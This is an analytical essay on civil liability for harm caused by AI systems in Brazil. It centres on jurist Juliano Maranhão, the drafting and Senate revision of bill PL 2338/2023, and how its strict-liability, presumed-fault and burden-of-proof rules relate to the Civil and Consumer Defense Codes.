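# Juliano Maranhão on civil liability for harm caused by AI systems in Brazil

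## Maranhão's role and the Brazilian law of damages

Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão is a law professor at the University of São Paulo and one of the jurists who drafted Brazil's artificial intelligence bill, PL 2338/2023. Part of the bill deals with civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm. It would determine who pays when an AI system injures a person or wrongly ruins a reputation, and what the victim must prove first. Brazil has not yet enacted the bill, so its courts decide such cases mainly under the Civil Code of 2002 and the Consumer Defense Code of 1990.

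Maranhão's standing in this debate comes largely from his membership of the commission of jurists (Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal) that the Senate set up in 2022 to draft an AI law. The commission's *Relatório Final* (2022) lists eighteen members and presents the draft as their collective effort. Some of the other members specialized in consumer law or damages, including Claudia Lima Marques, a leading scholar of consumer law, and Filipe Medon, who had already published a book on AI and civil liability. The draft's liability rules therefore show what the commission proposed, and are evidence of Maranhão's own opinion only where his own words support them.

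At a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, Maranhão said he was also a director of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law and of the Legal Grounds Institute, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). The institute runs a Brazilian forum on responsible AI for companies and public bodies that use the technology intensively. Maranhão said he chose his topic that day partly because of concerns raised in the forum. One of the bill's drafters was thus in regular contact with organisations it would bind.

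### From PL 21/2020 to the Chamber

The bill grew out of an earlier one, PL 21/2020, which the deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed and the Chamber of Deputies passed in 2021. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up the commission of jurists to rework it together with two Senate bills. The commission delivered its draft on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. A temporary committee then revised the text, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the new wording. The full Senate approved the new version on 10 December 2024, which put an end to PL 21/2020 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. In April the Speaker, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for it, which scheduled hearings from June to September (Comissão Especial do PL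 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished the report by 9 June 2026, when Motta ruled out a vote that week (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the trade publication Startupi reported a delay until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No report of a Chamber vote had appeared by early December 2026.

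If the deputies amend the text, it goes back to the Senate, and Motta wanted to reach an understanding with the senators before the vote.

### What a victim has to prove

An ordinary claim for damages in Brazil requires harm, causation and fault. Harm can be financial loss or what Brazilian lawyers call moral damage, such as an injury to honour or privacy. Causation links that harm to something the defendant did, ran or sold. Fault (*culpa*), in the broad sense used here, means that the defendant acted intentionally or without due care.

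Fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*) requires all of these. Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) still requires harm and causation, but whether the defendant was careful does not matter. Under an intermediate arrangement, presumed fault, a careful defendant can avoid liability but has to prove that care.

The burden of proof often decides the case, because a party that must prove a fact loses on that fact if the evidence is inconclusive. Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the claimant to prove the facts behind the claim and the defendant to prove the facts that would defeat it. It also lets a judge distribute the burden differently, with stated reasons, where one side could hardly meet it or the other has much easier access to the evidence.

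If a supermarket's delivery robot fails to stop on a public pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg, the harm is plain and a video of the collision may settle causation. Under a fault rule, the pedestrian must also show that someone at the supermarket, or at one of the firms behind the robot, was careless. Proving this can require expert evidence about a machine the pedestrian has never had access to.

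### The Civil Code: fault, with two large exceptions

Liability under the Brazilian Civil Code starts from fault (Câmara dos Deputados, 2002, updated text). Under Article 186, a person commits an unlawful act by violating a right and causing harm to another, even if purely moral, through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence. Article 927 requires whoever causes harm by an unlawful act to repair it.

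The sole paragraph of Article 927 imposes liability without fault in cases specified by statute, and also where the defendant's normal activity inherently involves a risk to the rights of others. The code does not list such activities. In 2002, a conference of jurists convened by the Federal Justice Council proposed a test in its non-binding Statement 38, under which the activity must place a heavier burden on a particular person than on the rest of the community. *Responsabilidade sem culpa no código civil* (Marchesi, 2008), a postgraduate monograph from six years after the code became law, is entirely about how to define a risky activity.

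That test leaves much unsettled for AI, because people use AI in activities of very different danger. A court could well find that a heavy autonomous truck creates a risk by its nature. The supermarket's robot, which moves at walking pace, is harder to classify. Software that drafts letters would seem to fall outside the test, although a false statement in one of those letters can ruin somebody. A victim who relies on the sole paragraph may therefore not know until the judgment whether liability depended on fault.

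Article 931 makes businesses liable without fault for harm caused by the products they put into circulation, subject to other cases in special laws. Its wording does not mention a defect or require the victim to be a consumer. Statement 43 of the same 2002 conference extended the article to development risks, which are dangers that science could not reveal when the product went on sale. If courts follow that reading, the robot's manufacturer could not defend itself by proving that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

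However, the article covers only businesses that put a product into circulation, so it excludes the supermarket in the example, which only uses one. It is also debatable whether a developer puts a product into circulation when it keeps a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet.

### The Consumer Defense Code: strict liability for defects

Consumers are in a stronger position because Article 12 of the Consumer Defense Code makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable, regardless of fault, for harm caused to consumers by product defects or by poor information about a product's use and risks. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect, given its presentation, its reasonably expected uses and risks, and the time when it entered the market. It does not become defective merely because a better product is released, such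 as a new version of the same software. Article 3 of the code counts immaterial goods as products, so software can qualify despite having no physical form.

Article 14 has a parallel rule for services. A provider is liable regardless of fault for harm from a defective service, meaning one that lacks the safety the consumer may expect. Independent professionals are an exception, since their personal liability still depends on fault. A doctor in private practice who follows a mistaken diagnostic program is therefore liable only if at fault, while the company that sold the program can be liable without fault.

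Both articles also shift part of the burden of proof to the company. A manufacturer avoids liability only by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was exclusively to blame. A service provider has to prove the absence of a defect or the same exclusive blame. Once the victim has shown harm and its link to the product or service, courts resolve doubt about the defect against the company.

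This reversal follows from the statute itself. Article 6, VIII also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof in the consumer's favour when the allegation is plausible or when the consumer is at a disadvantage, for instance because only the company has the technical information. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for federal statutes, distinguished the two kinds of reversal in 2011 in REsp 802.832. It also held that a judge should preferably order the reversal before the evidence stage ends, so that the company has a chance to meet its new burden. Article 6, VIII can help a consumer with matters that Articles 12 and 14 leave the victim to prove, such as the causal link.

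The pedestrian bought nothing from the supermarket, but Article 17 treats all victims of the event as consumers under the rules on defective products and services. Since the robot was serving a customer when it hit the pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the supermarket under Article 14 and the manufacturer under Article 12 without proving that either was negligent.

Article 2 of the consumer code defines a consumer as someone who acquires or uses a product or service as its final recipient. A factory that buys the same robot to carry parts along its production line would normally fall outside the code, though courts make exceptions for vulnerable businesses. A factory outside the code has to rely on its contract and the Civil Code. Harm by public bodies falls under Article 37, § 6 of the Constitution, which makes the state strictly liable for what its agents do to third parties.

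### Where AI strains these rules

Opacity is the most familiar difficulty. At the October 2023 hearing, Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, argued that AI systems must not remain black boxes and that people need to understand the criteria a system uses to judge them. In a damages case, opacity makes negligence hard to prove. The robot's logs may show that it classified the pedestrian as a shadow, even though no line of its code contains an identifiable mistake. The victim would need the training data, the test results and the internal warnings to prove negligence, and the companies hold all of these. Reversing the burden of proof works fairly well when a company has information that the victim lacks. It is harsher when the developer cannot explain the output either, because the developer then loses over a question that nobody can answer.

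The number of firms involved makes this worse. Maranhão told the same hearing that generative AI was turning a market of separately developed systems into a layered one. Some firms supply computing power, expertise and data. Others develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many applications run, or adapt them to a field such as law. Still others build the applications or use them in-house. The pedestrian could therefore face the supermarket, the robot's maker, a company that adapted the vision software and the developer of the underlying model. Under a fault rule, each can try to show that it took care with its own part and that the failure began elsewhere.

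Under Article 25 of the Consumer Defense Code, everyone responsible for the harm is jointly liable, so the victim may claim the whole sum from any one of them and leave the firms to divide it afterwards. If a component caused the harm, its maker is jointly liable with the firm that built it into the product or service. This rule fits an AI model inside a robot rather well. Article 942 of the Civil Code also makes those who caused the same harm jointly liable, but in a fault-based case the claimant must first prove that each was at fault.

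AI systems can also cause harm through behaviour that no one specifically chose. Mendes cited Amazon's recruitment system, which discriminated by gender because its data came from years of hiring men. To find a careless act in such a case, a claimant has to look further back, to the selection of the data, the testing, or the decision to use the system, and the defendant may have followed normal industry practice at each of those points. Mendes also insisted that responsibility must always fall on a natural person or a legal entity, never on the AI system.

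Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but must still prove causation. A woman rejected for a job by a biased system might have lost to a stronger candidate anyway, and if the system is opaque, she may be unable to show that the bias made the difference. For her, access to evidence and the burden of proof can matter more than the choice between fault and strict liability.

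Victims therefore face the most difficulty outside consumer law. The injured pedestrian already has the benefit of strict liability, a reversed burden of proof on defect, and joint defendants. Someone who can rely only on the Civil Code may have to persuade a judge that a particular use of AI is inherently risky, and must prove fault if that fails. The commission of jurists proposed tying the liability rule to the AI system's risk category instead.

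## Strict liability and presumed fault in the 2022 draft

PL 21/2020, the bill that the commission had to rework, passed the Chamber of Deputies on 29 September 2021 (Palhares, 2021, *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal*). Its Article 6, VI, required rules on the liability of those who develop and operate AI systems to be fault-based unless otherwise provided. Idec (2022), a consumer association, quoted this wording in a submission to the commission and objected that it conflicted with the Consumer Defense Code and the Constitution.

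The bill made an exception for consumers in a paragraph of Article 6, which kept consumer relations under the Consumer Defense Code. Caitlin Mulholland, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, noted this at the commission's hearing on liability regimes on 13 May 2022 (transcript in Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). The fault rule would therefore have mattered most to people not covered by consumer law, such as job applicants.

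Even for them its effect was uncertain. Article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities, is arguably a provision to the contrary, so a victim could still have relied on that article. Anderson Schreiber, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, told the same hearing that it made little sense for a statute to state a preference for one regime, because a later statute would have to turn the preference into a rule. He added that if Brazilian law favored any regime, it was strict liability.

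### Article 27: the duty to compensate and the two regimes

The commission replaced this rule with a chapter of three articles. Article 27 of the original PL 2338/2023, as published by the Senado Federal, begins with a duty that applies to all AI systems. A supplier or operator that causes harm must repair it in full. The duty covers financial and moral harm, to individuals or to groups. It applies whatever the system's degree of autonomy, so a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the software taught itself the harmful behaviour.

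A supplier is a person or organization that develops an AI system, directly or to order, to market it or use it in a service under its own name, even free of charge. An operator is one that uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The owner of a self-driving car on a family outing would therefore fall outside the chapter and remain under the Civil Code.

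The rest of Article 27 bases the liability rule on the system's risk category. Under § 1, suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems are strictly liable. For other systems, § 2 presumes that whoever caused the harm was at fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favour. High-risk systems are those used for any of the fourteen purposes in Article 17, which include recruitment, credit scoring, health care, critical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles that could injure people. Excessive-risk uses are mainly those that Article 14 bans, such as subliminal manipulation that leads people to endanger their health.

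The English translation by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* (2023), uses "objectively responsible" for strictly liable and "guilt" for fault. The chapter does not concern criminal guilt.

The two regimes can produce opposite results for a company that takes the same care with two AI systems. Suppose an employer uses one system to write letters and another to screen job applicants. It tests both, has trained staff check their output and corrects errors promptly. One letter falsely accuses a contractor of forging invoices, and the contractor loses other clients. Letter-writing is not on the Article 17 list, so the court presumes fault, but the employer can rebut the presumption with its records of testing and checking. If the judge finds them convincing, the contractor recovers nothing from the employer. The screening system rejects a woman because of her gender.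 Recruitment is on the list, so the same records are no defence, and the employer has to compensate her once she proves the harm and its cause.

To rebut the presumption, the employer must prove that it took due care, but it does not have to explain why the software invented the forgery. The chapter sets no standard of due care. A court would probably start from the duties in Article 19, which requires suppliers and operators of all AI systems to manage data properly, protect the system's security and be transparent about its use.

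The scope of the reversal in § 2 is less clear. The paragraph refers to the agent that caused the harm, which suggests that the victim must still prove causation and the defendant must disprove only fault. A broader reading, under which the defendant must also disprove causation, would oddly give victims of low-risk systems help with causation that § 1 does not give victims of high-risk ones.

Another difficulty is that § 1 makes suppliers and operators strictly liable only "to the extent of their participation in the damage". This could mean that each defendant owes only its own share. If a developer contributed 60% of the harm and an employer 40%, the victim would have to sue both to recover everything, and would bear the loss if one went bankrupt. But Article 27 begins by requiring full compensation, so the phrase may only govern how the defendants divide the cost among themselves. The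 chapter has no express rule on joint liability to settle the question.

Idec had asked for strict and joint liability for every use of AI. At the hearing, Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies also defended joint liability, with the companies left to dispute fault among themselves afterwards. If courts adopted the first reading, victims not covered by consumer law would lose the protection of joint liability in the cases with the most defendants.

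### Articles 28 and 29: defences and consumers

Article 28 lists the defences, and the defendant has to prove any it relies on. A company is not liable if it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. Nor is it liable if the harm came exclusively from the victim or a third party, or from an external fortuitous event (*caso fortuito externo*), meaning an unavoidable event unconnected with the company's activity. A flood might qualify, but a software failure normally would not, because it is one of the risks of running software.

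The list omits the consumer code's defence that the product had no defect, so a company can be strictly liable for a high-risk system that worked as designed. This addresses a problem Rosenvald raised at the hearing, that a supplier might argue a robot had no defect because it functioned perfectly and caused harm through its own creative autonomy.

Following good practice is also no defence to strict liability. Under Article 30, following a voluntary code may show a company's good faith, which the regulator considers when it sets sanctions. It could also help the company prove that it took care in a presumed-fault case. Under Article 41, companies that test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by the regulator, remain liable for harm to third parties.

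Article 29 keeps harm in consumer relations under the Consumer Defense Code, "without prejudice" to the bill's other rules. Companies would therefore remain strictly liable to consumers for defects, even when a system is not high-risk and § 2 would let a careful company avoid liability.

The words "without prejudice" leave unclear which rule prevails where the code is more lenient than the bill. Under the code, for example, doctors in private practice are liable only for fault. But Article 17 of the bill classes health applications as high-risk, and a doctor who uses one professionally is an operator, strictly liable under Article 27. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a practising lawyer and professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, had said at the hearing that such a doctor could not use the program's recommendation as an excuse but would still be liable only for fault.

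### The experts' advice and the commission's reasons

Three of the four experts on the May 2022 panel advised the commission to leave civil liability out of the bill. Schreiber argued that a useful rule would have to distinguish so many situations that liability would dominate the text. After a crash, for example, the right rule may depend on how autonomous the car was and on whether the victim was its passenger, another driver or a pedestrian. Mulholland thought legislating on the subject would be harmful, and Sampaio called it reckless. They thought existing law could handle AI, mainly through the general clause on risky activities and the Consumer Defense Code.

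Rosenvald was less categorical. He also wanted a longer debate, but he accepted a list of high-risk activities alongside Article 927, provided it could change with the technology. He argued that such a list would limit judges' discretion. This was the closest anyone on the panel came to endorsing what the commission eventually did.

Filipe Medon, one of the panel's moderators, asked whether liability should vary with risk. Mulholland described a European scheme with strict liability for high risks and presumed fault for medium ones, and found it interesting but premature for Brazil. Sampaio agreed and would have waited to see how the European debate developed. Maranhão did not speak during the panel.

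The Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal delivered its draft, with a liability chapter, almost seven months later. In its final report, the commission recorded the advice against such a chapter as a preliminary point and then turned to the criticisms of PL 21/2020. Its explanatory statement covers the new rules in a single paragraph. The commission wanted both suppliers and operators to be liable, and it graded their liability by risk for consistency with the duties in the rest of the draft. It gave no separate argument in the statement that categories drawn up to allocate compliance duties should also decide who pays damages.

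Some speakers at earlier hearings had asked for liability to depend on risk. Gustavo Camargo, for example, cited a 2020 resolution in which the European Parliament reserved fault-based liability for low-risk AI. Others wanted fault-based liability for all systems. Crisleine Yamaji, for instance, favoured it, possibly with a reversed burden of proof, and opposed confining it to low-risk systems.

### Does a risk category justify strict liability?

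Strict liability is easiest to defend for activities that can cause serious harm even when done carefully. Several entries in Article 17 qualify, including driverless vehicles, safety controls for electricity networks and software that dispatches ambulances. A list is also more predictable than the general clause in Article 927, because a patient or a company's insurer could usually check beforehand whether a use of AI is on it.

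Another argument for the commission's choice is that the supplier and operator, who would have to pay, are also best placed to prevent the harm. The supplier selects the training data and the tests, while the operator decides where to use the system and when to switch it off. Articles 19 to 26 already require them to test, document and monitor high-risk systems. Idec argued that a fault rule would weaken their incentive to monitor quality along a complex supply chain.

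Ivar Hartmann, a speaker at an earlier hearing, thought strict liability on its own was the worst option because AI is inherently unpredictable. He proposed exempting companies from it if they took on specific duties of good practice. This would reward precautions that a regulator can describe in advance. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for further precautions, since they pay for whatever harm remains. But under it, an exceptionally careful company owes the same damages as a careless one for the same injury. Rosenvald, who supported strict liability, wanted the law to treat exceptional diligence more favourably. For high-risk systems, the draft does this only when the regulator sets sanctions.

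Idec and Mulholland both centred their case against PL 21/2020 on how hard it is for victims to prove their claims. That difficulty is a strong argument against ordinary fault-based liability, but a much weaker one for preferring strict liability to presumed fault. Presumed fault already relieves victims of proving negligence, and extending it to all systems would spare every victim that burden without making careful companies pay. Strict liability also spares victims a dispute with the company's experts over whether its precautions were adequate, but its main additional effect is to compensate people for harm that due care would not have prevented. That has to be justified by the danger of the activity and the company's profit from it.

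Neither rule solves the problem of proving causation. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, asked the panel how anyone could prove harm from opaque technologies whose effects are often collective. Mulholland and Sampaio replied that proving the causal link would be harder than identifying the harm. Sampaio expected this to be especially hard when human conduct and an AI system had both contributed to the harm.

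The list in Article 17 arguably does not reflect very well how dangerous systems are. It covers autonomous vehicles only when they could injure people, but it covers health applications without that condition. Read literally, it could make a hospital strictly liable for a program that schedules appointments. It also omits some systems that can do serious damage. Idec gave the examples of a smart lock that fails and lets a burglar in, and of connected toys that hackers use to endanger children. Consumers who buy these products could rely on the Consumer Defense Code, but a company with the same lock in its office would probably have to rely on presumed fault.

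In the draft's defence, Article 18 lets the regulator add uses to the list after a public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. Some of its criteria are relevant to liability, such as earlier harm from a similar system and harm that is hard to reverse. But meeting one criterion is enough, and some concern other matters, such as how easily the data identify a person. So the regulator could add a system because of a privacy concern and thereby make its supplier strictly liable for a physical injury. Article 18 also refers only to identifying new cases, so it is doubtful that the regulator could remove an entry that proved too broad.

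A victim of a dangerous but unlisted system might still invoke Article 927 of the Civil Code, because Article 44 of the draft preserves rights under other laws. The defendant would answer that § 2 is the more specific rule and provides only for presumed fault. If the victim won, the omissions from the list would be much less harmful, because the list would guarantee strict liability for some uses without excluding it for others. The draft would have been better if it had said expressly that the list works this way.

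Under Article 13, suppliers classify their own systems before putting them on the market. Because liability depends on the risk category, they have a further reason to choose the lower one. The draft partly guards against this by letting the regulator reclassify a system and penalise a fraudulent or incomplete assessment. Article 17 also defines high risk by the system's actual use, so a court should not treat the supplier's label as decisive.

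The other main objection is that strict liability could discourage investment. A company that can be held liable however careful it is may avoid high-risk uses altogether, including beneficial ones such as medical diagnosis. Developers of general-purpose models face particular uncertainty because a customer can turn a writing tool into a recruitment system without telling them. The chapter does not exempt developers from strict liability for uses they never indicated. They would have to argue that their participation was small or prove that the customer alone caused the harm.

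Medon asked whether strict liability necessarily discourages innovation. Mulholland recalled similar warnings about the Consumer Defense Code in 1990. She said that production had continued to develop and that a known rule helps companies plan for their risks. Sampaio also rejected the idea that strict liability holds innovation back. The code's history shows that strict liability and new products can coexist, but not how many products companies abandoned, and nobody on the panel offered figures on the cost for AI.

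The draft would have changed little for companies that sell AI to consumers, because the consumer code already makes them strictly liable for defects. Any loss of investment would come mainly from uses outside consumer law, such as recruitment. Mulholland, Schreiber and Sampaio saw compulsory insurance as a promising way to spread the cost of liability, though Schreiber warned that Brazil would first have to decide what kind of insurance to require. The draft includes neither compulsory insurance nor a compensation fund, so a small supplier would have to buy insurance or bear the risk itself.

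## What Maranhão has argued

*Inteligência artificial aplicada ao direito e o direito da inteligência artificial* (Maranhão, Florêncio and Almada, 2021), published the year before the Senate set up the commission of jurists, reviews the international debate on AI regulation. Maranhão later spoke at Senate hearings in October 2023 and July 2024, mostly about investment. He did not choose between strict and fault-based liability in either speech or in the article's discussion of regulation, though he may have done so elsewhere. The article and speeches are still relevant to liability because they discuss why harm from AI is hard to detect and how many firms are involved in a single system.

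### Opacity and the search for a remedy

In the 2021 article, Maranhão and colleagues argue that people who want to contest an automated decision, such as a rejection for a job or a loan, first need to know the criteria behind it in terms a human being can understand. They argue that individuals and groups need such criteria to identify the harm an AI system does them and to seek a remedy, in court or elsewhere.

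Following the researcher Jenna Burrell, they attribute opacity to three causes. The mathematics may be too complex, the data processing may be too large even for specialists to follow, and it may be unclear how an organisation uses the system. Trade secrets and state secrets can increase the opacity. Some companies may also deliberately keep their operations opaque to confuse regulators.

This difficulty arises before any question of fault. A woman rejected by a biased recruitment system may never find out that it treated men differently, in which case she will not sue, whatever the liability rule. At that stage, a right to an explanation, which the commission later included in its draft, would help her more than a change in the burden of proof.

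Maranhão and his co-authors identified the problem of opacity but did not discuss who should have to prove what. Two speakers at the commission's panel on civil liability in May 2022 did draw conclusions about liability from opacity, according to the Senado Federal's minutes. Caitlin Mulholland, asked about defects under the Consumer Defense Code, said that a system nobody can explain is defective, although one would still have to ask whether the defect exceeds what people could reasonably expect. Nelson Rosenvald recommended collective lawsuits. He cited a case in which prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro sued a company for varying its prices and blocking customers by location. The need for an explanation conflicted with the company's trade secrets, and he thought a collective suit could overcome that obstacle much more efficiently than individual claims.

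Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law already requires whoever controls a fully automated decision to provide information about the criteria and procedures used. Maranhão and colleagues observe that this wording suits systems that programmers build from explicitly represented knowledge, because a person can retrace their steps from premises to conclusion. Machine learning systems instead find statistical patterns in past cases. One model they cite predicted with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, but an accurate prediction does not justify a ruling.

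They therefore recommend combining the two techniques in systems for legal work. Their proposal does not cover recruitment, but a recruitment system that could give reasons for its decisions would also help rejected applicants prove what caused their rejection.

Maranhão and his two co-authors saw some advantages in general principles, which leave room for technology to develop and give society time to learn about AI before deciding how to regulate it. But vague principles can also take the place of rules that would protect people, which critics call ethics-washing. Legislators therefore must decide when to turn a principle into a legal rule and which legal instrument to use. The three authors wanted to develop the principles sector by sector, starting from concrete cases in fields such as medicine, law and commerce.

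This resembles the advice that Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes gave the 2022 panel. She thought Brazil might eventually pass an autonomous-car law that distinguished between levels of autonomy, but she opposed applying the same liability rule to car makers and medical software developers. Maranhão and his co-authors, however, were discussing ethical principles, and a country can have separate ethical standards for medicine and commerce while applying one liability rule to both.

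### A chain of suppliers

At the October 2023 hearing, Maranhão focused on what generative AI meant for the bill. He started from the market's layers of infrastructure firms, firms that build or adapt foundation models, and firms that apply them. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he mentioned two legal issues that this raised but thought neither was crucial. One was how to define suppliers, operators and users, and the other was the authorship of works that AI generates. He wanted to leave authorship to the courts instead of regulating it in advance, because it is extremely complex under copyright law.

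The definitions matter for liability because Article 27 of the commission's draft requires suppliers and operators to compensate for harm. Those two roles do not fit neatly with Maranhão's three stages. A company that only rents out processors would probably be neither a supplier nor an operator. A firm that adapts a general language model to legal documents, Maranhão's own example, may well be the supplier of the adapted system. It is less clear whether the original model's developer is also a supplier of that system. If the system invents a damaging accusation, the answer could determine whether the victim has a claim against that developer.

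Thiago Sombra, another member of the commission, spoke next and connected the chain to responsibility for harm. He mentioned the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's work on labels and watermarks, which could show where one developer's role ends and another's begins and, as far as possible, define the limits of each one's responsibility. Such labels could help companies divide the cost of a claim among themselves. Victims would welcome them less if courts used them to limit what each company owes to its own share.

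Business representatives returned to the issue on 2 July 2024, at the hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Marcos Ferrari of Conexis Brasil Digital, which represents telecommunications operators, wanted the law to give developers and operators separate degrees of responsibility. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of information technology companies, guessed that more than 90% of the models used in Brazil came from third parties, mostly abroad. He asked the senators to consider this when assigning responsibilities.

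If Neumann was roughly right, many victims would sue a Brazilian company that had not built the model, because it is the company they dealt with and can take to court at home. Under joint liability, that company would then have to pursue the foreign developer for its share. Maranhão feared that Brazil would only apply other countries' models, and this would be a legal disadvantage of that position, though he did not make this point himself.

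### The case for an investment chapter

Maranhão's own concern was economic. In 2023 he said that a large foundation model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so Brazil had to decide which parts of the AI supply chain to enter. He thought it could lead in Portuguese language models and perhaps become important for other Latin languages. In 2024 he added medical image analysis, and pointed to the data held by Brazil's courts and public health system. He also included energy as the first part of the chain, and argued that Brazil would have a lot to sell if international rules required AI to run on clean energy.

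He did not think either of the competing bills would achieve this. Supporters of PL 21/2020 said the detailed governance rules in PL 2338/2023 could hold back investment, while supporters of PL 2338/2023 replied that vague principles gave investors no legal certainty. Maranhão answered that neither bill contained specific rules to remove the institutional obstacles to investment in innovation.

Maranhão gave the example of public procurement, where he said the contracting rules were too rigid for buying a solution to a specific problem, so public bodies tended to develop AI internally. He also wanted to direct the national science and technology fund towards computing capacity, databases and specialist training. Other proposals would have made it easier for companies to work with public universities and given more support to small and medium-sized firms.

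Maranhão also proposed spending some of the money in the Fund for the Defence of Diffuse Rights on AI systems that benefit consumers, for instance by narrowing the gap between what they know and what companies know. The fund's revenue includes damages that courts award for collective harm. This proposal was the closest he came to the law of damages, but it concerns how to spend the money after a court has held someone liable. At the 2022 panel, Mulholland had recommended collective funds as a way to cover harm from AI.

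Maranhão told the Senate in 2023 that the commission had discussed rules to promote development but left them out. In July 2024 he said that he had pressed hard for a chapter on investment. He also said that the original bill had no rules on the subject, although in 2023 he had called its article on regulatory sandboxes a step in that direction.

By then the Senate's temporary committee had responded to such criticism with a preliminary text listing eleven measures to encourage innovation. Maranhão complained in July 2024 that the latest version had cut them to three, essentially sandboxes and support for smaller companies. He considered that support very important but insufficient to get Brazil into the global market. The eleven measures had not satisfied him either, because they were only guidelines and he wanted binding rules, or a deadline for the government to issue them. He also called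 the removal of the diffuse rights fund a step backwards.

Figures that Neumann presented that afternoon support what Maranhão said about scale but raise a doubt about the remedy. Neumann put the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at almost 200 million dollars and that of a model xAI was then training at 1.8 billion. He put the science ministry's budget for innovation projects that year at no more than 13 billion reais. At the exchange rate he used, the xAI model alone would have taken about three quarters of that budget. Adapting existing models is much cheaper, and Maranhão placed it at the same stage of the chain as building them. However, in the surviving parts of his speech, he did not say how Brazil should divide its money between the two. The transcript has gaps because his connection failed repeatedly during the July 2024 speech.

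### Do clear duties deter investment?

Neumann used the investment argument against the bill's duties. He expected governance to cost more than the AI project itself in some cases, and warned that companies might stay out of high-risk uses. Maranhão did not ask the Senate to relax the duties in either speech, as transcribed. He said in 2024 that regulation should include more than restrictions and governance, which is a request to add to the bill.

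Bruno Bioni, who had also sat on the commission, defended the duties at the October 2023 hearing, where he spoke before Maranhão. He argued that regulation is compatible with innovation because people need clear rights and duties to trust one another in business and to adopt a new technology. He compared innovation to a marathon rather than a sprint. Fabricio da Mota Alves, another member of the commission, said that with predefined standards, developers know what they have to do when they build a system. Laura Schertel Mendes argued instead that the purpose of regulation was to reduce errors and discrimination, with stricter rules for riskier systems.

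In July 2024 Paula Guedes, of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, cited a study in which the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. For those systems, the extra regulatory cost would be close to zero in sectors that already had such obligations, and 5% to 10% elsewhere. The estimate weakens Neumann's general warning, but it covers the cost of complying with European rules, not what strict liability would cost a Brazilian company in damages or insurance.

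Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian Bar Association said that without federal regulation the government would find it harder to put public money into AI companies or university projects. On this view, Brazil needs regulation to get the investment Maranhão wanted.

Badaró's and Bioni's arguments are compatible with Maranhão's. Brazil could pay for Portuguese-language models and still require their suppliers to compensate people the models harm. The two policies would conflict mainly over cost, since strict liability raises companies' costs for high-risk uses and public funding lowers them.

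The case for investment also does not determine which liability rule to choose, so Maranhão's call for investment is not evidence that he favoured either fault-based or strict liability. An investor in a model developer might prefer a fault-based rule but still accept strict liability if operators bore most of the cost of claims.

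## Burden of proof and the two codes in the Senate text

The Senate removed the commission's automatic link between an AI system's risk category and the liability rule. Under the version now before Brazil's National Congress, victims' claims fall under the existing codes, and judges determine the liability regime in each case. The liability chapter, Articles 35 to 39, mostly confirms law that would apply anyway. Its main addition is Article 37, on the burden of proof.

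The Senate also replaced the draft's suppliers and operators with developers, distributors and applicators (*aplicadores*). Applicators largely correspond to the draft's operators, and their role includes configuring or maintaining the system or supplying data to run it. The bill calls all three "AI agents", a term that refers to people and organisations, not software.

### Articles 35 and 36: which code applies

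Under Article 35, liability for AI harm in consumer relations "remains subject to the liability rules" of the Consumer Defense Code and related legislation, "without prejudice" to the rest of the bill. Article 36 repeats this wording for harm from systems "exploited, employed or used by AI agents", but refers to the Civil Code and special legislation.

The chapter omits the draft's general duty to repair harm in full however autonomous the system is, although Article 3 still lists full compensation among the bill's principles. It also omits the draft's list of defences, so a company can use any defence the applicable code allows.

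The sole paragraph of Article 36 governs how a court chooses the liability regime in a particular case. Unless another statute provides otherwise, the court must consider "the level of autonomy of the AI system and its degree of risk", "the nature of the agents involved", and whether legislation already has a liability regime for those agents.

The criterion about the parties is fairly easy to apply. For example, a public hospital is liable under the Constitution, while a doctor in private practice is liable only for fault. Article 39 supports this by keeping the liability rules of specific statutes in force. The draft left unclear whether a doctor who used diagnostic software would become strictly liable, and the Senate text largely resolves this in the doctor's favour.

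Autonomy and risk are harder to apply because the paragraph does not state their effect. More of either presumably favours strict liability. Outside the cases that statutes specify, however, the Civil Code imposes strict liability only for inherently risky activities, so the criteria probably serve to determine whether an activity is inherently risky. A victim would argue that any use on the bill's high-risk list is. The company would reply that the commission had proposed this link and the Senate removed it.

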